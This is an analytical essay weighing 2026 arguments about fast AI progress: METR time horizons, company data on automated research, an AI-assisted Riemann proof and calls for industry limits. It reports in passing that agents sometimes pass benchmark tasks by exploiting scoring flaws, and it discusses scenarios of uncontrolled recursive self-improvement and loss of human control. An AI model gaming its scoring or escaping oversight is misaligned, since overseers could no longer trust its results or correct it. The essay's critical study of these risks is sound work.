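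METR has since published a later point to compare with these lines. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November 2026, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling every 3.6 months. For September, when OpenAI released Astra, the 89-day line predicts a horizon of about 48 hours, the 131-day line 24 hours and the 196-day line less than 15.

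The forty-hour figure is closest to the fastest trend line. Two more doublings at the new rate would reach month-long tasks in about April 2027. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed again and Faisal's figures are second-hand. Still, anyone who dismissed the faster trend as a blip in January has so far been wrong about the benchmark.

### Where the measurement is weak

For much of 2026 METR could hardly measure the best models. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were likely to take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. In February it estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which added to the impression that AI was speeding up. But as Lee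 (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the range around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein insisted that the group meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating adds to the noise, because agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR checks for this with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide which results to change. When only a few tasks separate the leading models, a handful of these decisions can shift a model's time horizon considerably.

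Other critics doubt that the horizon means much even when METR can measure it well. Marcus accepts that METR built its tasks carefully but considers human time a flawed measure of difficulty. METR replies that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, at least within its own set of tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. He also stresses that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR concedes. Agents don't have to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks punish mistakes. He concludes that the chart reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

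METR's own cautions support most of his argument. Its first announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), noted that models could not reliably handle even low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. METR times people who have no prior context for the task, like a new employee or freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do what someone who knows the project does in a day. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole product instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving, but at very different levels and with less robust data. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

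In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputed that the chart confirmed AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the chart was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, because even a steep line would take years to reach long projects. The line has since become steeper, which weakens that argument more than the warning about misreading.

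In its November update, METR tried to address the complaint about realism by including tasks that require judgement. In one exercise, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them. According to MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to define. A company may wait months to learn whether it chose a good research direction, which makes it hard to train or test models on such choices.

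### Companies' figures on automated research

Writers who fear an intelligence explosion care about METR's chart mainly as an indirect sign that AI may soon do AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish more direct figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which follows a September report, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help.

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
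|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day | 0.5 (May) | 5.7 |

The last two rows measure how much AI the researchers use, and they can use it heavily while benefiting little. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster. The success rates are more informative, but they vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que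 sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the company's latest model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024.

OpenAI compiles all these figures about itself and sells the agents they describe, though its willingness to publish unflattering numbers counts in its favour. Naam, a sceptic, has made the most effective use of those numbers so far. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adjusts OpenAI's success rates for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and calculates that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. Estimates of this 80% horizon based on METR's chart are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than his figure for Google. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew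 far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

OpenAI's figures nevertheless show rapid growth at the lower standard of 50% success. If typical tasks in its two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's kind of curve to the success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. But it suggests how both sides can be right. Agents got much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, while the length of task a researcher could confidently hand over barely changed.

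Naam's comparison supports his view of current AI better than his forecast. It shows that a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks corresponds to at most a few hours of real research, so anyone who reads the chart as a description of office work is badly mistaken. If performance on real work improved at the same rate as the benchmark, that gap would delay month-long projects but not prevent them. Naam also makes the stronger claim that performance on real work improves more slowly, but his evidence is a few months of data from one company, whose researchers kept changing what they asked of the agents.

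Anthropic has published less detail, but it let METR inspect its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's report of 5 November 2026 found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Improvement was measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that the true acceleration on well-defined tasks was about twofold, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

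In informal polls, employees gave far higher estimates, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

### Whether progress feeds on itself

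Anthropic has set itself a threshold at a doubled pace, the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans, by then, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely. Anthropic's August risk report put its models below the threshold. Based on the November report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks they have crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

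Anthropic's own documents had given lower figures. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with it in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher than the Haiku card's because it included unreleased models. If the three figures were plotted as a trend line, part of the rise would reflect better data on the same acceleration.

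Naam offers another explanation, arguing that much of the speed-up came from Anthropic catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR allows that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. OpenAI's record is consistent with a smaller speed-up. On its internal version of Epoch's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster, far from double. If AI help alone were enough to double the pace, a company whose researchers each run several agents at once should probably show a larger speed-up.

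Outsiders cannot weigh these explanations properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". The company was about to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had recently called for a slower pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. This makes METR more credible than the company would be, but readers still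 cannot check the 80% figure for themselves.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. That would make AI a large contributor, but for a loop to keep accelerating, what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort must stay above 1. A single doubling does not show whether they do, because it could be the start of such a loop or a one-off gain from handing AI the parts of research that are easiest to automate.

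The second possibility has some support from inside the companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), on OpenAI's September report, explains that tasks that resist automation could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time. Computing power could become a limit too. The researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion.

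One experiment tests AI research skill without relying on a company's account. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. Above a budget of $3,300, none of the models was better value than a person.

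The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. Both leading models predate GPT-6 Astra and the unreleased systems behind Anthropic's speed-up, so the result may already be out of date. METR could repeat the test with newer models. A sharp rise in the $3,300 figure would be better evidence of a loop than further growth in companies' spending on agents.

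## Arguing from a landmark achievement

A writer who argues from a landmark achievement rather than a trend line has to show that a single result is evidence about everything else AI might do. The main example of 2026 is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November. Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited it to argue that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it.

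### What Alpöge and Claude produced

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have two coordinates and so fill a plane. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros, apart from one regular and well-understood series, lie on a single vertical line in that plane. If he was right, the primes are distributed about as evenly as possible, and the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of *x*. According to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, thousands of other theorems depend on the assumption that he was right.

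Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he held back a written version because the machine-generated draft was more than 250,000 pages long. He said the method also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader statement on which many other results depend.

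The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that certain equations do not have too many solutions, Stepanov built an auxiliary function with a repeated zero at every solution. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of solutions. Showing that a zero repeats requires something like a derivative, and whole numbers don't have one. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the part of the note that describes the substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge started from a toy version of the problem and chose the setting in which to repeat the trick. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is √*X* for a sum of length *X*.

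Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

However, Claude had human guidance and earlier work to draw on. A trained number theorist chose the approach, and the timeline in his note opens with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, producing a smaller result along the way. The version of Claude behind the proof is experimental and not available to the public, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*, so outsiders cannot test how much of the work it could do with a less expert partner.

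The proof overshadowed another announcement made the same day, a solution by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. OpenAI had said in September that its agents had resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI describes the November result as the stronger of the two.

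People supplied the central idea here too. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing the "forcing" approach, which uses a term that most experts leave out of the equations. Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the approach about a year before the September announcement, working with Anthropic's models, and published related results within a day of OpenAI's. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

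### What the Lean check establishes

On 21 November two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the Riemann proof. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" in it.

A Lean proof can mislead by stating a theorem that only resembles the famous one, assuming something unproved, or exploiting a bug in the program that checks it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how a reviewer named Sutherland tested for all three. He confirmed that the proof addresses the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, not a version Alpöge wrote himself. He found no assumptions beyond the three that Lean normally accepts. He also ran the proof through several independent checkers, including nanoda, which accepted it in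 about 28 minutes, and con-leche, which accepted it in just over three. According to the joint statement, con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the check.

Together these tests leave very little room for error. But they show only that the theorem is true, and mathematicians also want to know why. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work and compared it to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express. Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly and expects it to become much simpler.

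The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must first appear in a qualifying outlet and win general acceptance, and that at least two years must pass after publication. Alpöge therefore cannot receive the prize before late 2028.

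News outlets often confused these stages. International Business Times correctly called the conjecture unverified on the day of the announcement. But Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, still described the proof as "undergoing mathematical scrutiny" on 23 November, two days after the certification. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, called it a "claim" in Fortune the same day. The New Indian Express compared Lean to a calculator that gives an answer without showing how it got there. This is nearly the reverse of the truth, because the code contains every step, though far too many for a person to read.

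### Wang's essay as an argument

Wang published his essay on X on 22 November. It had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites, and drew alarmed responses from both sides of American politics. Business Today and Raj quote enough of it to set out the reasoning:

1. The Riemann Hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and a machine has now helped to prove it.
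2. The hardest problems in nearly every other major field are easier, and so is AI research.
3. What models still lack in those fields is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Developers have closed gaps of this kind before.
4. Models will therefore be able to automate all AI research and improve themselves at a superhuman level.
5. People could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

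He concluded that the industry should leave its present path, and that what people do in the next year will matter a great deal.

The argument depends on ranking all intellectual work on one scale of difficulty. People consider the Riemann Hypothesis extremely hard because the best mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years, but that record measures how hard it is for people. A system that can draft 250,000 pages in a few weeks has different strengths from a person's. Until someone simplifies the proof, nobody can tell how much of it needed deep insight and how much needed stamina that no person has. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who works without AI, has a rival draft of more than 900 pages, which he says is far from ready. If it holds up, the problem was within human reach.

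Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first nuclear weapons, wrote that "the discovery of the atomic bomb is a homework problem" next to the Riemann Hypothesis. This is his most quoted line, but it weakens his own case, because a project can demand less intellect than a theorem and still take far longer to finish. Even if he is right about the physics, the United States needed years of work by more than 100,000 people to make the bomb. Most of that work was building and running plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which in Wang's terms was plumbing and experimentation.

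He cites AI's recent past as evidence that such gaps close quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. Wang argued that these problems already required more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or business. Over the next two years, developers supplied the missing knowledge and practical skills, and models became strong at coding and cybersecurity.

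That history supports him up to a point, since people who dismissed the contest results as a stunt failed to anticipate what came next. But nearly two years after o3 passed Wang's threshold, OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the longer research tasks that the company measured. So even if a model had enough raw intelligence for such work in 2024, that was a poor guide to when it would do the work reliably.

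Mathematics also has an advantage that few fields share, in that a computer can check whether an answer is right. Understanding AI suggested that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest theorems and still "struggle to plan a wedding". The newsletter allowed that the proof might equally foreshadow faster progress in AI, since improving a model resembles the kind of optimisation these systems excel at.

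AI research resembles theorem proving in that researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but the measurement can take much longer. It took con-leche about three minutes to check 17 million lines, whereas a large training run can take weeks or months and require very expensive computing power. An automated researcher with good ideas would still have to wait for results, unless small experiments reliably predicted large ones. Wang mentioned experimentation as a remaining gap but treated it as one that developers will fill, when it might instead limit how fast AI research can progress.

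Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, objected that proving a stated conjecture differs from inventing a new framework. Someone else had posed this problem and defined what would count as success. Much of the value of research comes from deciding what to ask, and a model that can prove a conjecture may not be able to do that.

The objection is sound, but it would be weaker if the proof contained a new framework. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof would work "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of the subject. No one can tell whether this proof contains such ideas until someone has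 read it.

Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, rejects a cruder form of this objection. Within a week of the announcement, a colleague told him that AI is incapable of creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström says this moves the goalposts. Hardly any human mathematician has met this standard either, and a company does not need Riemann's level of creativity to make its models train faster.

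The argument that automated research leads to lost control needs two further assumptions. The first is that progress keeps accelerating. The proof adds little to Chan and colleagues' estimates on that point because it shows what a model can do once, not how quickly the returns to research diminish. The second is that the process runs "fully unconstrained". Wang is probably right that people could not control such a process, but companies decide whether to run it without constraints. He made the same point when he attacked the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable.

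### A warning sign named in advance

In a post that thezvi reprints, Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a different argument from the proof, calling the Riemann Hypothesis "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Commentators had picked out this problem beforehand, which matters because anyone who looks back through a year of results can find one that seems ominous, and earlier successes might have reflected problems that happened to suit machines. Yudkowsky himself had asked readers in December 2024 to imagine how they would feel on hearing that an AI had proved the hypothesis.

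Naming a sign in advance protects against choosing the evidence after the fact, but it doesn't show that the sign means what people said it would. In the best-known early mention, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to finish the job. His example is about a harmless-sounding goal with no limit on the means. It doesn't imply that any system able to find the proof must be dangerous, and the real proof took about six weeks of work with a mathematician.

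Yudkowsky does give a reason for the link. He expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. This is narrower than Wang's claim about nearly every field and easier to defend, because it would still hold if fields without clear tests lagged. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work comes before 15%, and the same machines can do the rest. The comparison holds only if the same training methods will take AI the rest of the way.

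Bayes' rule shows how much the proof should change a reader's mind. Let *G* be the claim that skill of this kind will soon carry over to AI research:

odds of *G* after the proof = odds before × P(proof if *G* is true) / P(proof if *G* is false)

If such a proof was ten times as likely in a world where the skill carries over as in one where it doesn't, a reader who gave *G* an even chance should move to 91%. If it was only twice as likely, the reader should move to 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but Yudkowsky and Understanding AI disagree about the ratio. The possibility that mathematical skill stays within mathematics is a reason to expect great theorems even without major consequences, which keeps the ratio low.

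Readers who had already watched AI solve many open problems had less reason to change their minds. Alpöge and Claude had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in the summer, and OpenAI had released hundreds of results in October. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, reported that he felt only a small lurch at the news because earlier advances had already changed most of his view. The date surprised many others, including Tao.

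Faster progress would not necessarily mean a higher chance of disaster. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) replied to the mathematician Timothy Gowers and others who had taken the proof as a bad sign for safety. Snider accepts that the proof points to an early arrival of powerful AI, but he considers it lucky that superhuman research ability came before broad autonomy in the real world, since researchers may be able to use the first to prepare for the second. He admits that nobody planned this order and that companies are also training models for autonomy. The advantage lasts only until broad autonomy arrives, and it helps only if companies use some of that research ability for safety.

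### What others asked for

Wang's demand was vaguer than his forecast. CzechCrunch noted that he did not say what laboratories should change or how Meta would act, and that he mentioned neither Alpöge nor that a competitor's model had done the work. In a follow-up on 23 November, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reprints, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. He also cited a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that laboratories use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to pursue self-improvement.

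Outsiders could at least check this policy if companies published how they divide their computing power. It would also suit Meta, though that does not make the policy wrong. Meta has billions of users to serve and, according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, weaker models than its competitors.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on the same day as Wang's essay. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Over *N* tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

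L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score, where lower means better predictions, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, the typical probability its models give to the right token has risen from about 37% to over 45%. Pachocki believes such small gains produce entirely new abilities.

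OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Hindustan Times called this a cap, but The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* explains that an industry standard would set a first limit and the milestones that developers must meet before exceeding it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he sees the need as urgent because he warns AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor it.

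Sam Altman immediately backed Pachocki's call for industry-wide limits and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect. A company can endorse such a proposal without giving anything up. OpenAI did make a concession by publishing its own scores, because competitors can now see where it stands.

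Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of the metric. Laboratories use different test data. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it ignores improvements made after the first stage of training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly extended what models can do. The lowest possible score is also unknown. As models approach it, each small improvement in the score should correspond to a larger increase in intelligence, so regulators would need to set later limits closer and closer together.

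For a safety limit, the most serious of these problems is that perplexity doesn't reflect later training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone, set just below GPT-4's score, would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. The score has begun to improve again since GPT-5.3, so the metric would register more progress today, and Pachocki wants other measurements used alongside it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considered perplexity a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of AI's recent contribution to research has been getting more out of the same hardware. Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which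 score. Without such predictions, it is hard to decide where to set a limit.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded on 25 November, according to Sina's *微软AI负责人警告* (2026). He wrote that the industry was crossing a threshold and, TechRadar reports, called safety and alignment "the only thing that matters". In September, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct that commits its models to accepting human intervention and shutdown, though it is meant to guide models from 2027. Suleyman also doubted that perplexity scores from different laboratories are directly comparable, so his appeal came with no agreed measure of the threshold.

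Discussing Suleyman's remarks, TechRadar pointed out that Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but no comparable tool can guarantee that an AI agent will respect every restriction while it operates a computer. The proof thus demonstrates ability in the kind of work that people can check most easily, while Suleyman is concerned about work they cannot check.

Some coverage connected the proof with the stock market. An early version of the Fortune headline placed Wang's warning in "the same week the Nasdaq wiped out its entire 2026 gain". Lichtenberg reported the two events together but did not say that one had caused the other. His article also mentions Anthropic's stock market listing, and Jensen Huang's resignation from the chip maker Nvidia and his reinstatement on the Monday. Either could have moved technology shares. The timing in the headline is the only basis for reading the fall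 as investors' judgment on superintelligence.

### Three smaller landmarks

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post. Searching a scattered literature is a valuable skill, but Weil had claimed that GPT-5 solved problems no one had solved before.

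The episode gave sceptics good reason to distrust the next announcement, but it was weak evidence that a real one would never come. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI treats this as the start of the run of results that led to the Riemann proof. The two episodes differed in what outsiders could check. In 2025, the only evidence that the problems were unsolved was a label on a website, whereas Alpöge released code that independent groups could test in a day.

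Other commentators treat their own experience with AI as the landmark. The economics blogger Noah Smith has described on his site, Noahpinion, how coding agents changed his mind about AI. Readers can try these tools themselves, unlike an unreleased version of Claude. But, as with Shumer's essay, the experience comes mostly from software development.

A test score can also become a landmark, and then the test conditions matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In March 2026 the best frontier models scored about 0.5%. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes information between a model and the test) and 99.9% on a harness with features, designed by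 OpenAI, for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Both that score and the higher one, 99.9%, are accurate, but the lower score compares models under equal conditions, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with tools built to suit it. The higher score may be more relevant for predicting how AI will perform in use, since companies do build such tools for their customers. It can't support a claim that the model alone improved from 62.7% to 99.9%, because the foundation published both scores on the same day. Even the lower score is a huge advance on March, so a writer can argue that AI is progressing quickly without citing the higher one.

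## Arguing from what insiders say

Independent groups could check the Riemann proof within a day, but nobody can check a warning about future AI systems that way, so readers have to judge the person giving it as well as the claim. That person is often an insider, meaning a current or former employee or executive of a company that builds frontier models. In 2025, newspaper commentators cited insiders to argue that AGI was near. In September 2026, a resignation, an estimate of the chance of human extinction, a television interview and a chief executive's essay all came within five days.

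### Two New York Times pieces from March 2025

The Oman Observer's *AI will soon be smarter than humans* reprints a column by Kevin Roose, who writes about technology for The New York Times. Roose expected at least one company to claim that it had built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. One of his main reasons was that employees and executives of the leading AI companies tend to be the most worried about how fast AI is improving. They also know more than the public because they work with unreleased systems.

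Roose found it unusual for people in an industry to worry like this. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that the apps could cause chaos, and Mark Zuckerberg wasn't testing whether Facebook could help someone make a biological weapon. By contrast, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was saying that AGI was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Roose that within a year or two, very many AI systems would be much smarter than people at almost everything.

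Insiders have access to unreleased systems, so they are good witnesses to what AI can do today, and perhaps to what the public will see in a few months. That access helps much less with predicting the world in five years, since insiders have to extrapolate like everyone else. The comparison with social media is also weaker than it looks. Roose himself wrote that people recognised the risks of Facebook and Twitter too late. The fact that insiders failed to warn of danger in that case doesn't show that their warnings would be reliable.

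He conceded that executives stand to profit from exaggeration, so he pointed to three people outside the companies: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden administration's top AI adviser. He also cited test scores, which don't depend on anyone's word. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on a set of hard competition math problems, and its o1 model scored 74% several months later.

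Of Roose's arguments, his case for preparing early depends least on what insiders say. He thinks most of the preparations he had heard proposed, such as stronger cyber defences and a modern energy supply, are things governments should do anyway, so he would have them start even if AGI didn't arrive until 2036. This reasoning works for cheap measures, but it can't justify an expensive one such as halting development, which would be worthwhile only if the danger is real.

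The same month, Ezra Klein interviewed Buchanan on his New York Times podcast. Staff at AI companies, researchers who follow their work and former White House officials had told Klein that AGI was only a couple of years away, and many had been calling him to convey the urgency, according to the episode description, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein trusted Buchanan because the big AI companies were not paying him, as Belshaw quotes him saying in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*. Buchanan thought that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. He described the Biden team's work as a foundation for something that would come after the team had left office, according to a transcript passage in the forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*.

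In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. Klein's evidence also has a selection problem, because people who believe something enormous is about to happen have more reason to call a journalist than people who expect nothing much. A well-connected writer can therefore hear a consensus that exists mainly among the people who call him. Buchanan was one of Klein's callers, and Roose cited him too, so readers convinced by both pieces were relying partly on the same former official. The AI companies did not pay Buchanan, but much of what he knew about their unreleased systems presumably came from them.

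### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their reason, quoted in Reece (2026), was that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

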